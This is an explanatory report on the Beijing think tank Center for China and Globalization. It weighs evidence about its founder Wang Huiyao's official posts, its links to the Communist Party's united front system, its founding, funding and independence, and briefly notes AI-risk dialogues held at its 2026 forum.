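# The Center for China and Globalization: its government ties and the dispute over its independence

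## What CCG is and how the united front works

The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) is a think tank in Beijing that works on trade, migration and China's relations with other countries. Wang Huiyao, also known as Henry Wang, and Mabel Lu Miao founded it in 2008 and still run it, Wang as president and Miao as secretary-general. CCG calls itself non-governmental. Critics say Wang's official posts and the center's origins tie it to the united front, the Chinese Communist Party's strategy of winning over, organizing and guiding people and groups outside the Party, in China and abroad. The dispute is partly about the facts of CCG's case and partly about what "non-governmental" can mean under Communist Party rule.

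### The think tank and its work

Chinese think tanks come in three kinds, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study by MERICS, a German institute that specializes in China. Official think tanks sit inside Party or state bodies and are led by Party secretaries. Semi-official ones belong to public organizations and work under administrative and political supervision. Civil think tanks belong to no public organization and must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. MERICS gives CCG as an example of the civil kind. In China, the label "non-governmental think tank" means only that the institute has a civil registration and is not part of a state or Party body. MERICS also rates civil think tanks as having the least direct impact on policy and notes that poor access to data can hamper their work.

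CCG makes up for some of this by bringing people together. It holds more than 100 events a year, from press conferences to large annual forums, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China Globalization Think Tank Foundation* (2024), a profile that reads like promotional copy. It also publishes research on globalization, investment, the movement of skilled workers and the Belt and Road Initiative (China's program of infrastructure projects abroad), and sends delegations to conferences overseas.

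English-language readers are more likely to encounter CCG through its newsletters. The East is Read publishes briefings based mostly on mainland Chinese sources and carries a notice that CCG takes no position on the issues raised. Its sister publications are Pekingnology and CCG Update. Zichen Wang, who edits them, spent over 11 years at the state news agency Xinhua before joining CCG in October 2022. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's undated profile, *Zichen Wang*, lists nearly 20,000 subscribers for Pekingnology and 11,000 for The East is Read.

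CCG also cites a credential from the United Nations when it describes itself. On July 24, 2018, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) granted special consultative status to 210 non-governmental organizations, and "Center for China & Globalization, Limited" appears among them in ECOSOC's *Decision 2018/252* (2018). Holders of this status may attend the Council's meetings and issue statements. (The city profile uses the name "Foundation" where the UN list has "Limited", which suggests that more than one legal entity may stand behind the CCG name.)

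CCG's UN status confirms its formal standing but doesn't settle whether it is independent of the Communist Party. The United Nations' *Resuming Session, Non-Governmental Organizations Committee Recommends 53 Groups for Status* (2018) explains that a committee of 19 member states vets each applicant's mandate, governance and finances. On the day the committee recommended CCG, questions from the American delegate held up two other Chinese applicants, while CCG's application went through. CCG therefore satisfied a group of governments that included the United States. But China's own delegate took part in the committee's work, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone examined CCG's relations with the party.

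### Why Western institutions deal with it

Much of CCG's foreign work is Track II diplomacy, in which people who do not formally represent their governments discuss matters between states. In April 2025, CCG held a roundtable in Washington with nearly 30 scholars and policy experts from institutions including the RAND Corporation, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations. Participants discussed how China and the United States might manage their rivalry, and suggested crisis communication channels and more cooperation on climate and public health, according to *CCG Holds High-Level Expert Dialogue on China-US Relations*, a short report from the Turkish research center ANKASAM.

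A year later the talks turned to artificial intelligence. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing two weeks before President Trump was due to meet President Xi there. The three Americans, who came from separate policy institutes, stress that they traveled as researchers and policy practitioners, without a government mandate. They discussed loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. Mark Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor and govern AI systems from within. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had served on the National Security Council staff, presented a method that colleagues had adapted from intelligence practice to spot early warning signs.

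They spoke at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum and at the 12th China and Globalization Forum in Beijing, which CCG hosted on April 26, 2026. According to the participant list on Kishore Mahbubani's website, Kelly was at the forum's China–US roundtable with a former deputy chief of the US embassy in Beijing, a former commercial diplomat from China's embassy in Washington, and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kelly and colleagues count the side meetings with researchers, officials and industry representatives among the most substantive conversations of the trip. They do not distinguish the Shanghai meetings from the Beijing ones, so it is hard to tell how much CCG's forum contributed.

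They go for the reason usually given for dealing with CCG, that staying away does not reduce the risk and leaves American voices out of the discussion. The other attraction is the guest list. The East is Read's *Register Now for the 12th China and Globalization Forum* lists six former officials of China's Ministry of Commerce, including two former vice ministers, though only three of the six had confirmed. Serving ambassadors from Norway, Croatia and Turkey had also confirmed, as had the head of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. One day at such an event may save a foreign researcher without contacts in Beijing months of writing letters.

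Wang's career before CCG helps explain how he came to host events like this. Born in Hangzhou in 1958, he entered university after China restored its entrance examination in 1977, then spent a couple of years as an official in the foreign trade ministry, the forerunner of today's Ministry of Commerce. He left to take an MBA at the University of Windsor in Canada. He worked as chief trade representative in Quebec's government office for Hong Kong and Greater China, and held senior posts at two Canadian engineering companies, SNC-Lavalin and AMEC-Agra. The Wilson Center's *Huiyao Wang*, a speaker's biography from a Washington research institution, also lists doctoral studies at the University of Western Ontario and the University of Manchester, a senior fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School and a visiting fellowship at Brookings. With this background, he knows how Western think tanks work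 and whom to invite. As a Chinese who studied abroad and came home, he also belongs to a group that the united front has long courted.

### How the united front works

*China's United Front Work*, a primer from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, briefly describes the system and reprints parts of the Commission's 2023 report to Congress. The Commission is a US government body, and the primer covers only Chinese influence activities that could plausibly harm the target country, so it is likely to include more about threats than about the routine activities of associations. The Commission also relies in places on testimony by Alex Joske, an Australian specialist on the united front and a critic of CCG, so the two are not fully independent sources where they agree.

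The united front goes back to Lenin's idea of forming a temporary alliance with friends and lesser enemies to defeat a greater one. Mao called it a "magic weapon", and Xi has revived the phrase and told all Party officials to take part.

The Party directs united front work at people who have influence it lacks. Inside China, they include leaders in business, academia and religious organizations who are outside the Party. *Battling for Overseas Hearts and Minds*, a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how the Party seeks to reach foreign officials, businesspeople and others who can advance or block policies it cares about. The Party also seeks to reach the Chinese diaspora, ethnic and religious minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs, and people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The chapter covers both propaganda and united front work, which overlap, but united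 front work is more personal because it relies on relationships with particular people and groups.

Associations and honorary posts make those relationships last. The clearest case is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that gives seats to prominent people from outside the Party. Delegates gain standing and access to officials. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that the Party also tells delegates at the annual meeting how to describe its policies to Chinese and foreign audiences, and that delegates then often deal with foreign governments, companies and universities. Community organizations abroad may get money, logistical help or advice.

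What the Party asks for in return varies. Often it wants to speak on a group's behalf. In The Strategist's *The party speaks for you* (2020), Joske argues that the Party co-opts representatives of social groups, claims the right to speak for those groups, and draws legitimacy from the claim. Sometimes it asks for practical help. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, groups in Australia, Canada, Britain and elsewhere collected scarce medical supplies and sent them to China, apparently after directives from a united front agency for returned overseas Chinese. Joske and the Commission also connect parts of the system to covert political influence, technology transfer and intelligence collection. Neither the primer nor Joske's article accuses CCG of any of these.

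In the primer, the Commission accepts that community organizations with united front links probably have "varying degrees of autonomy", that they might not take direct orders from any united front body, and that ordinary members may know nothing of their leaders' contacts. This passage is about diaspora groups abroad, not think tanks in Beijing. But if it also applies to think tanks such as CCG, a person's place in the network does not by itself show how much direction that person receives.

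### The department and the wider system

The United Front Work Department (UFWD) is one department of the Party's Central Committee, though writers on CCG often use its name as if it meant the same thing as "united front." It coordinates work toward the diaspora, Hong Kong, Taiwan, ethnic minorities and religious groups, and it has smaller counterparts inside Party committees down to the local level. According to the Commission, most Chinese embassies and consulates also have UFWD personnel.

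The united front system is much larger than the UFWD and includes dozens of Party bodies, ministries, military organizations and civic groups, many of which do not answer to it. The Party's International Liaison Department, for example, is a separate Central Committee department that deals with more than 600 foreign political parties. A person can therefore take part in the united front system without working for the UFWD, so even a true denial of UFWD affiliation does not rule out a place in the system.

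Two associations come up often in the dispute, and Wang has held posts in both. The Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA) brings together Chinese people who studied abroad. It is more than a century old and predates the Communist Party, but Axios' *Semafor's China problem* (2023) describes it as now under the UFWD's direction. The Commission lists the WRSA among "quasi-official organizations" that advance Party-state interests while appearing non-governmental, and says its purpose is to encourage people with foreign educations to contribute knowledge and technology to China's modernization.

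The China Overseas Friendship Association (COFA) is closer to the UFWD than the WRSA is, since the WRSA has a history and a membership that predate Party control. The UFWD runs COFA to maintain ties with Chinese people abroad and also uses COFA's name as the public name of its own Ninth Bureau, which makes it difficult to separate the association from the department.

### Four questions about independence

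Arguments about CCG tend to conflate several questions. Axios contrasts CCG's claim to be independent with its founding "under the auspices of" the WRSA, as though its origin settled the matter. CCG cites its UN status to support calling itself "non-governmental", as though a legal category settled it. The dispute involves at least four questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

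Who founded CCG is disputed, because CCG once named a WRSA committee as an initiator and later called that statement incorrect. The answer would be only limited evidence of who controls CCG now, since a founding body can keep control of an organization for decades or lose it.

CCG's accounts and donor lists would show who funds it. Even if all its money were private, that would not fully settle whether it is independent, because Chinese companies and donors have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the authorities.

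The power to direct a think tank is different from the power to punish it. MERICS finds that even private Chinese think tanks work "within strict red lines" and under rules that reward the research the party-state wants. All of them can therefore be punished, so the power to punish does not distinguish CCG from any other institute in Beijing.

The formal demands on Chinese civil organizations can also be explicit. *UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, by staff of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, another US government body, examines 41 mainland organizations that made submissions to a UN review. Staff found charters online for 27 of them, and 24 of those required loyalty to the Party. These groups had chosen to write to the UN about China, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese civil organizations, and the count does not show what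 CCG's own charter requires. It does show that a charter can describe an organization as non-governmental and also require loyalty to the Party. It is harder to establish whether anyone gives CCG instructions beyond these general limits. Some critics would say they don't need to establish this, because an organization can serve as an influence channel, a means by which a government shapes opinion or policy abroad, without receiving direct orders.

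Whether CCG tells foreign audiences about its Party ties is a separate question from how close those ties are. CCG convened its May 2025 forum, with over 300 participants from nearly 60 countries, jointly with the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries. It disclosed the partnership in its own article, which CPNN's *300 Participants from 60 Countries Attend Annual Forum of China and Globalization* excerpts. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission puts that association in the same quasi-official category as the WRSA, and a foreign guest would be unlikely to guess this from the association's name.

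## Wang Huiyao's official posts

Critics who place CCG in the united front system usually start with its president, Wang Huiyao. While running CCG, Wang has held posts in a government advisory office, a minor political party and at least eight associations and institutes. These posts differ widely in who fills them and what duties they carry, and several may have ended.

### Counselor to the State Council

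Wang's most senior post was counselor to the State Council, China's central government. Premier Li Keqiang appointed him in February 2015. Counselors study policy questions and make suggestions to the government.

The State Council published national regulations on counselors' work in its gazette in November 2009, as Decree No. 565. Provinces and regions have since written their own rules under the decree. The Inner Mongolia government, for example, issued detailed provisional rules for its counselors in *内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅关于印发自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法的通知* (2019). The rules for the State Council's own counselors may differ in places but are based on the same decree.

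In Inner Mongolia, the head of the regional government appoints counselors, mainly from the minor parties and people with no party, though Communist Party members with expertise are also eligible. The counselors' office takes nominations from government leaders and other bodies, then vets each candidate's ability, political character and honesty. Candidates must be well known and uphold the Communist Party's leadership. Counselors can take their views straight to the region's leaders, ask departments for information and attend some government meetings by invitation. Their duties include commenting on draft regulations, criticizing the government's work and taking part in "patriotic united front work". The office grades them every year. The government can dismiss them for bad grades two years in a row, for three unexplained absences in a row within a year, or for activities that are inappropriate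 for a counselor and have harmful results.

This post is more than an honor but less than an ordinary government job. The Party makes a similar distinction in the CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党统一战线工作条例* (2020), its regulations on united front work. Under Article 45, counselors' offices and their sister institutes for culture and history both have a "united front" character, but the offices are also "consultative" and the institutes "honorary". At least 70 percent of counselors must come from outside the Party.

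So the post is officially part of united front work. The 2020 regulations came out almost six years after Wang's appointment, but the connection is much older. In August 2020, Li gave certificates to 11 new counselors and described the founding of the counselor system as pioneering work for the Party's united front, according to the State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020). The head of the UFWD attended the ceremony. At city level, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Counselor's Office of People's Government of Beijing Municipality* lists implementing the Party's united front policy among the office's duties.

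It is less clear how much control comes with the post. Chinese regulations distinguish between leading a body, which includes the power to give it orders, and guiding it, which is looser. Under Article 9, the UFWD leads the Party group inside the federation of industry and commerce but only guides the work of counselors' offices. Article 48 is more intrusive. It requires Party bodies, coordinated by the UFWD, to keep track of prominent people outside the Party, including their political conduct, thinking and, above all, stance on major questions of principle. Wang almost certainly counted as such a person while he was a counselor, and he would have known that his reappointment depended on staying acceptable. That is a reason for him to be cautious about what he and CCG publish, even if nobody ever gave him an instruction.

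Wang's term as a counselor has ended, though the exact date is unclear. In June 2026, the website of Les Rencontres Économiques, a French conference, described him as a "former Counselor". An undated brochure from the Center for China and Globalization also calls him a "Former Counselor", and it must date from December 2021 or later because it mentions that Olaf Scholz later became German chancellor. The Counselors' Office still had a page for Wang among its members in October 2019. In Inner Mongolia, a first term lasts up to five years and a renewal up to three. If the State Council works the same way, Wang probably left in early 2020 or early 2023. Inner Mongolia's age limit of 70 would not explain his departure, since he did not turn 68 until July 2026.

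### How a counselor's advice reaches a ministry

As counselor, Wang argued for making it easier for foreigners to live in China. In February 2017, the Counselors' Office ran an item under Wang's name on its English website about recruiting talent from the world's 7 billion people instead of only China's 1.3 billion.

Under the Inner Mongolia rules, a counselor can put a proposal like this directly to the government's leaders or send it through the counselors' office to the departments concerned. Departments must deal with counselors' suggestions promptly and tell the office what they have done, but they do not have to agree with the suggestions. At the 2020 ceremony, Li went somewhat further and asked all departments to study the counselors' suggestions well and implement them.

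In 2020, the Ministry of Justice published draft rules with new paths to permanent residence, which set off a nationalist backlash against the plan and against Wang. The draft went in the direction he had recommended, but his advice may not have led to it. The government wanted foreign scientists and investors, so it had its own reasons to loosen the rules, and Wang was probably not the only person suggesting it. The proposal he submitted and the ministry's reply would be better evidence of his influence, but Chinese ministries do not usually publish such correspondence.

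In this case, Wang was trying to influence the government, whereas critics mostly worry about what the Party can get him to tell foreigners. He wanted to change a policy that much of the Chinese public seems to have preferred as it was, and he could press for the change because the state had given him a channel. The government already partly favored what he was asking for, since attracting skilled people from abroad had been Party policy for years.

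### The Jiusan Society and the united front associations

Wang belongs to the Jiusan Society, one of the eight minor parties that China permits, and has sat on its central committee. Article 12 of the Communist Party's regulations defines these parties as accepting its leadership and cooperating with it fully. They advise, take part in consultations and may criticize within limits, but do not compete with the Communist Party for power. Under Article 16, Communist Party committees help them with staffing, funding and office space, so they are not financially independent either.

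The society's national congress elects the central committee every five years, most recently in December 2022, so a biography that gives no date for Wang's seat could refer to an earlier committee. The seat is a position in a political party, not a government job. It may matter to CCG mainly because it made Wang a natural candidate for other posts. The Party reserves most counselors' places for people like him and, under Article 45, also recommends prominent non-Party people for positions in associations.

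The regulations list 12 groups that united front work is meant to reach, and Wang belongs to at least four of them. He is a member of a minor party, an intellectual outside the Communist Party and a returnee from study abroad. As head of a civil organization, he also belongs to what the Party calls the "new social strata". Wang is therefore a target of united front work himself, and his posts show that the Party has worked to keep him close. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether he also does such work on others, such as the foreign guests at CCG's forums.

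Wang's vice chairmanship of the WRSA, the association for people who studied abroad, is better documented. CCG used the title for him in a statement in May 2018. Under Article 18 of the CPC Central Committee's regulations, the WRSA is a "bridge" between the Party and people who have studied abroad, and an "assistant" in the Party's work with them. CCG replied to critics in 2023 that Wang's role on the association's council had been advisory and not formal employment.

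The reply is believable but incomplete. Chinese associations often give such titles to well-known people who have their own careers, and a vice chairman of this kind need not draw a salary or manage staff. But "advisory" understates the role, because a vice chairman lends his name to the association and helps represent it, and this association has an official duty to assist the Party. Critics overstate the role when they treat it as proof that Wang worked for the UFWD.

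The post at COFA, which the UFWD runs, brings Wang closer to the department. Press reports in 2018 described him as a standing director. The English title is misleading, because "director" is the usual translation of *lishi*, a member of an association's council. A standing director sits on the smaller group that meets between full sessions, but does not run the association. Still, the UFWD probably would not have given a seat to someone it did not trust, so the post is fair evidence that Wang was in good standing with the department at the time. It is weak evidence for 2026, since none of his three biographies compared below includes it.

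Joske reported in 2020 that Wang had once served on an advisory board of the UFWD. If this is right, it is the most direct of the ties, because it does not run through an association. Advising a department is different from being on its staff, and the role would mean little if the board only met once a year to hear speeches. But if the board helped plan work with returnees, Wang's role would seriously weaken the case that he is independent of the united front.

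### Talent policy and the Thousand Talents program

Two other posts tied Wang to ministries. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Wang Huiyao*, lists him as vice-chairman of the China Association for International Economic Cooperation, under the Ministry of Commerce, and as chairman of the China Global Talent Society, under the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security. In June 2013, the Ministry of Commerce's website listed him among the association's part-time vice presidents. His long connection with that ministry may help explain the former commerce officials on CCG's guest lists.

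The talent post matters more because it involves CCG as well as Wang. In its brochure, CCG describes itself as the site of the human resources ministry's "International Professional Committee for Talents", which is probably a different translation of "Global Talent Society". It also calls itself a "National Talent Research Facility" of the Central Talent Work Coordination Group, which belongs to the Party's Central Committee. Neither label proves that CCG takes money or orders from the ministry or the Party, but these are institutional ties that CCG advertises. They are harder to reconcile with its claim to be non-governmental than a council seat that Wang holds in his own name.

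In these posts, Wang worked on how China could attract and keep skilled people, both foreigners and Chinese who had gone abroad. Some American journalists have gone further and called him an architect of the Thousand Talents program. The Party's Organization Department, which manages senior appointments, launched the program in 2008 to recruit scientists and entrepreneurs from overseas. The description is damaging because US officials later linked the program to the transfer of American technology to China.

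There is good evidence that Wang had a part in the program. He studied it, promoted its aims and led an institute formally attached to it. He became founding director of that institute, the South China Global Talent Institute in Guangzhou, in late 2012. It belonged to a center set up to help the program's recruits start businesses, and it produced an advisory report on how to improve the program.

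Calling Wang an "architect" of the program implies that he helped design it, which the dates do not support. The program began in 2008, the year he and Miao founded CCG. The Guangzhou institute followed in 2012 and his appointment as counselor in 2015. Li Yuanchao, who headed the Organization Department at the time of the launch, is the official most clearly associated with it. Wang may have given informal advice before 2008, which would not appear in a list of posts. On the available evidence, "adviser" or "promoter" is accurate, but "architect" is not established.

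### How Wang's biographies present the posts

Organizations publish different biographies of Wang. The shortest, on the website of the Global Labor Organization, a network of labor economists, lists all his official roles simply as "Adviser to the Chinese government".

| Post | World Economic Forum (online in July 2026) | Les Rencontres Économiques (online in June 2026) | Global Labor Organization (undated) |
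|---|---|---|---|
| State Council counselor | Listed as current | Listed as former | "Adviser to the Chinese government" |
| WRSA vice-chairman | Listed as current | Absent | Absent |
| Posts under the commerce and human resources ministries | Listed as current | Absent | Absent |
| Posts under the foreign ministry | Absent | Two, listed as current | Absent |
| Jiusan Society, COFA, UFWD advisory role | Absent | Absent | Absent |

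The two longer biographies disagree on whether Wang is still a counselor, and the French conference's is more likely to be right. It credits him with more than 100 books and the World Economic Forum's with over 70, so the Forum's is almost certainly an older text that nobody has updated. Its present tense is therefore poor evidence that Wang is still vice-chairman of the WRSA or still holds the two ministry posts.

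The newer biography lists different official connections. It names Wang as a director of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs and of the China National Committee for Pacific Economic Cooperation, both under the foreign ministry. He is also a standing director of an institute under the central bank and a distinguished professor at China Foreign Affairs University. "Director" here probably again means a council member. These posts fit with the Track II diplomacy that takes up much of his time, and suggest that his formal ties have moved from talent and trade toward foreign policy.

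The evidence is mixed on whether the omissions are meant to conceal Wang's united front ties, which Senator Marco Rubio publicly questioned in 2018. The World Economic Forum's profile names the WRSA, even though its readers are mostly foreign. Hosts also shorten biographies and tend to drop posts that have ended. But all three profiles leave out the Jiusan Society, COFA and the UFWD, and none mentions the united front. A foreign reader can learn from them that Wang advised the State Council, but not that the Party classes the counselor's post as united front work.

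## Who founded CCG, who pays for it and how freely it speaks

Wang's posts tie him personally to the united front system. Whether they also tie CCG to it depends partly on how the think tank began, and CCG has given two different accounts of that.

### Two accounts of the founding

In an October 2015 press release about a report on climate policy, CCG said that two bodies had initiated the think tank, the "China Global Talents Committee" and the "Suggestions Committee" of the WRSA, the association for people who studied abroad.

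*Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI*, an undated notice from the University of Southern California's U.S.-China Institute, similarly says the WRSA "has created a think tank", CCG. The delegation represented the WRSA's Policy and Advisory Committee, probably the Suggestions Committee under another translation. It included Wang, as vice chairman of the WRSA and director general of CCG; Miao, as a research associate of the committee; and Gao Zhikai, known in English as Victor Gao, who later became a vice president of CCG.

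In June 2020, Joske published a report on the united front system for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. He counted the creation of CCG among the WRSA's most successful activities.

CCG rejected this version in "Facts about CCG", a statement it published on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after its partnership with the news startup Semafor drew criticism. CCG denied that the WRSA had "founded, run, or financed" it. According to the statement, private think tanks faced strict legal requirements, and CCG's staff had incorrectly named the WRSA as an initiator to help CCG survive. They chose what they saw as CCG's "most plausible link to an organization with over 100 years of history".

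This explanation is believable up to a point, since a small private institute in Beijing had good reason to borrow a respected name, and a line in a press release is not a legal record. But CCG is admitting that it published a false account of its origins because the account was useful, which makes its later account harder to trust. It had a reason to exaggerate the link in 2015 and a reason to play it down in 2023, when its foreign partners were under pressure. The phrase "most plausible link" also implies that some link existed.

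The California notice makes the explanation a little harder to accept. The need to survive under Chinese rules does not easily explain why the delegation's hosts gave the same account, since an American university has no say in whether a Chinese think tank can operate. The hosts may have copied the account from a standard handout or misunderstood their guests.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Miao were both active in the WRSA, Miao in the committee that sent the delegation. They could have started the think tank with the committee's name and contacts but without the association's money or instructions. This is probably the best reading of the evidence, though CCG's original registration papers would be better evidence than either side's later statements.

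MERICS reports, citing CCG's website, that Wang stayed on the WRSA's council until 2021, 13 years after CCG was founded. The WRSA says that the Party's Central Secretariat leads it and that the UFWD manages it on the Secretariat's behalf. The long overlap between CCG and Wang's role at the WRSA probably matters more to the question of independence than the wording of the 2015 release.

### Joske's method and ASPI's funding

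Joske described his research method in *Decoding united front work from Australia to Europe*, an interview with Sinopsis, a Czech-based project that studies China. Earlier research, including his own, had often started with a suspicious person or group abroad and looked for links back to China. For the ASPI report, he started with the leaders of the united front system in Beijing and worked outward to its agencies, platforms, fronts and targets. He argued that governments could use such a map of the system to identify networks before anyone in them was caught breaking the law.

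This approach is good at finding connections but much weaker at showing who directs whom. In one of Joske's own cases, united front agencies befriended some of the most senior executives of the accounting firm Deloitte's China business and gave them positions in bodies such as the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. Those ties don't show that the Party founded Deloitte or runs it. The case against CCG is stronger, because CCG itself once named part of a united front association as an initiator, but this doesn't show what, if anything, the WRSA told CCG to do. Joske also accepts that investigators will often struggle to show that influence work involves anything secret or unlawful.

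ASPI's own independence has also come under attack. USCC's *Alex Joske* (2023), a witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, calls ASPI "government funded". In June 2020 the Australian Citizens Party, a minor party fiercely hostile to ASPI, found an $80,000 grant from the Dutch foreign ministry listed in the report's acknowledgements. The party's newsletter also lists an annual grant from Australia's Department of Defence, sponsorship from arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Australia, and money in 2019 from the American, British and Japanese governments and NATO.

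These funders may influence which subjects ASPI studies and how threatening it makes them sound. That is a reason to check Joske's claims, but his claim about CCG's founding does not depend on trusting ASPI, since CCG said much the same in its 2015 release. The newsletter is also partisan. It presents united front work as little different from any other country's informal diplomacy, which is hard to reconcile with the Party's own regulations.

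### What the law demands of a private think tank

CCG is a civil organization under Chinese law. Zichen Wang, the newsletter editor who has also been CCG's deputy secretary-general since December 2025, says Beijing's civil affairs department has given it a 4A rating, the second-highest for such organizations. The rating is a sign of good standing with the local authorities.

In May 2017, China issued national rules for "social think tanks", its official term for privately run ones. *Social think tanks earn recognition* (Chen, 2017), published in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the rules as a promise of support for institutes that the government had once marginalized. Their foreign staff, for example, might get public health insurance. The rules also tightened control over the institutes. According to China Development Brief's *Chinese government issues new policy on think tanks*,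 the nine bodies that issued them included the Ministry of Public Security and the Communist Party's propaganda and personnel departments.

Under the rules, a private think tank registers with a civil affairs department, and a second body supervises its work. Business Standard (2017), an Indian newspaper, reported that the supervisor would be either the provincial federation of social sciences or an authority in the think tank's field. Unregistered organizations may not call themselves think tanks.

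MERICS lists political and ideological work, Party building, personnel, seminars and foreign exchanges among the things a supervisor reviews. A think tank that loses its supervisor can lose its registration. CCG is especially exposed to this oversight because seminars and foreign exchanges are most of what it does. It would therefore be useful to know who supervises CCG, but Zichen Wang does not name the supervisor when describing CCG's status to newsletter readers.

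The rules came two years after the 2015 release, so they cannot be the legal requirements that CCG said had troubled its staff. But China had required most civil organizations to find an official sponsor long before 2017, so the pressure CCG described was real.

Local versions of the rules state the Party's role explicitly. In 2018, Chongqing's civil affairs bureau and eight other city bodies made upholding the Party's leadership the first principle for private think tanks, and told them to follow the Party's theory and policies as they develop. They also said the purpose of such think tanks is to serve Party and government decision-making. Chongqing's rules do not bind an institute in Beijing, but they put the national rules into effect, and Beijing is unlikely to be less strict about the Party's role.

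It is unclear whether CCG has a Party branch. The Party's constitution calls for one in any organization with at least three full Party members. CCG has nearly 100 researchers and staff, and educated professionals in Beijing are more likely than most Chinese people to be members, so it probably has a branch or shares one with other organizations. A branch would be weak evidence of outside control, because many private and foreign-owned companies in China have one. Some branches have real authority over appointments, while others only hold occasional study sessions. It would be more useful to know who leads the branch and whether that person can overrule Wang or Miao.

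### Where the money comes from

CCG has described its funding in slightly different ways. In its May 2018 release, it said that private and corporate donors provided most of its money and that it had no government funding. On its website, it mentions donations and grants from Chinese private companies and multinational corporations. Zichen Wang says more precisely that the government has no budget for CCG, so the think tank relies on donations and grants from companies and individuals, and on fees for research, events, training and publishing. Its paying clients come from both "public and private sectors".

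CCG can receive public money even though it has no line in the state budget. A ministry might pay for a study, or a city government for a conference on attracting foreign investment. Western think tanks do similar work for their own governments, and a fee for a particular job leaves more freedom than an annual subsidy. But CCG's freedom also depends on how much of its income comes from public clients. It could risk offending them if they provided 5 percent, but not if they provided half.

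Zichen Wang gives no amounts, donor names or share of income from public clients. It is unclear whether CCG publishes full accounts. China requires registered foundations to publish annual reports with audited figures. If the "Foundation" in the Beijing government's name for CCG is a legal foundation, its reports would be a good place to look, though they might not include income that goes through another entity, such as the "Limited" on the UN's list.

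ASPI is more open about who funds it. It names funders such as Lockheed Martin and the Dutch foreign ministry, so its critics can argue about what they wanted for their money. CCG gives only a general description of its funding. That description may well be true, and no evidence has emerged that the WRSA or the UFWD finances CCG. But the description is too vague to show how much CCG depends on any one donor or client.

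### What MERICS means by "private"

The 2024 MERICS report is the best outside support CCG has, and also one of the more careful criticisms of it. The report classes CCG as a civil think tank and describes it as "private, without official governmental affiliation".

The same report compares CCG with the Chongyang Institute, a semi-official think tank at Renmin University in Beijing. The institute started with a grant from a private investment company and still gets much of its money from private sources, but the university's Party committee supervises it and can veto its activities and start disciplinary proceedings. MERICS thinks the committee probably has little effect on daily management. CCG has no such parent institution, although its supervisor under the 2017 rules may have some of the same powers.

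MERICS says CCG uses its private status to act as an "unofficial diplomat" that promotes Beijing's official narratives abroad, finds out what foreigners think of Chinese policies and tests their reactions to new ideas. If an idea is poorly received, Beijing has not committed itself to anything. On this view, CCG's distance from the state is partly why it is useful to Beijing. The profile gives no example of officials handing CCG an idea to test, so it is better evidence that CCG is useful to Beijing than that it takes instructions from Beijing.

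The report also concludes that CCG is probably "more closely entwined with party-state structures than it wants to let on". This conclusion rests mainly on the WRSA connection, and the report notes that the evidence is not direct confirmation. CCG responded in a statement that it is neither a government nor a Party body and that it works to improve communication between China and other countries. MERICS still considers CCG worth talking to because it offers more flexible conversations than official channels do.

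In a 2020 book chapter, Joske and Jeffrey Stoff linked CCG to another part of the Party, the International Liaison Department. They identified the department as the coordinator of a think tank alliance that supports the Belt and Road Initiative and includes CCG. In its brochure, CCG says that it belongs to the Belt and Road Think Tank Alliance, and that it was a founding member of an alliance that the Ministry of Finance set up for research on the United States.

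Belonging to an alliance is a looser tie than having a supervisor, and members may do little more than attend meetings and put a logo on their websites. But CCG chose to join and to advertise its membership, and a Party department is unlikely to coordinate such a group without expecting members to speak well of the Belt and Road Initiative. CCG's research on the initiative is therefore harder to treat as independent than, say, its work on visas.

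Every Chinese think tank risks punishment, including closure. The Unirule Institute of Economics, founded by five economics professors in 1993, was one of the country's best-known private think tanks and argued for market reform. The authorities forced it to shut in 2019. CCG is still open and can bring former vice ministers to its forums. The authorities must have found CCG more acceptable than Unirule, whether because it agrees with them, avoids certain subjects or has better connections.

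### Attacks and removed posts

CCG's defenders can point to the attacks it has faced from Chinese nationalists. In 2020, nationalists vilified Wang for supporting the Ministry of Justice's draft rules on permanent residence for foreigners. They attacked CCG again in October 2025, after it praised a new visa for young science and technology graduates from abroad.

These attacks show that CCG will defend an unpopular policy, but they are poor evidence of its independence from the government, because CCG was on the government's side in both cases. The ministry had drafted the residence rules, and the government had created the visa. The critics were members of the public who thought officials were giving too much to foreigners.

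A 2021 CCG event is better evidence. Chinese scholars there spoke bluntly about the country's poor image abroad, with one criticism being that China's propaganda for foreigners simply repeated what it told its own people. Nationalists then attacked CCG and the scholars, and media posts about the event began to disappear. It is unclear whether censors ordered the removals or the platforms and publishers acted on their own to avoid trouble. Either way, the discussion went further than someone with power over those posts would allow.

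Even so, the speakers were criticizing how China presents itself, which the leadership was also unhappy about. Xi told the Politburo in May 2021 that the country needed to present a more "lovable" image. Arguing that official propaganda fails to persuade foreigners is risky in China, but it can also be advice on how to improve that propaganda.

CCG returned to the subject in October 2023, when it launched a book on think tanks with a seminar. According to MERICS, participants complained that it was getting harder to get approval to travel or meet foreigners, and that they then had to stress official messages that convinced no one abroad. CCG deserves credit for giving them a platform. Their complaints also suggest how little freedom Chinese think tanks have, and CCG depends on foreign contacts more than most.

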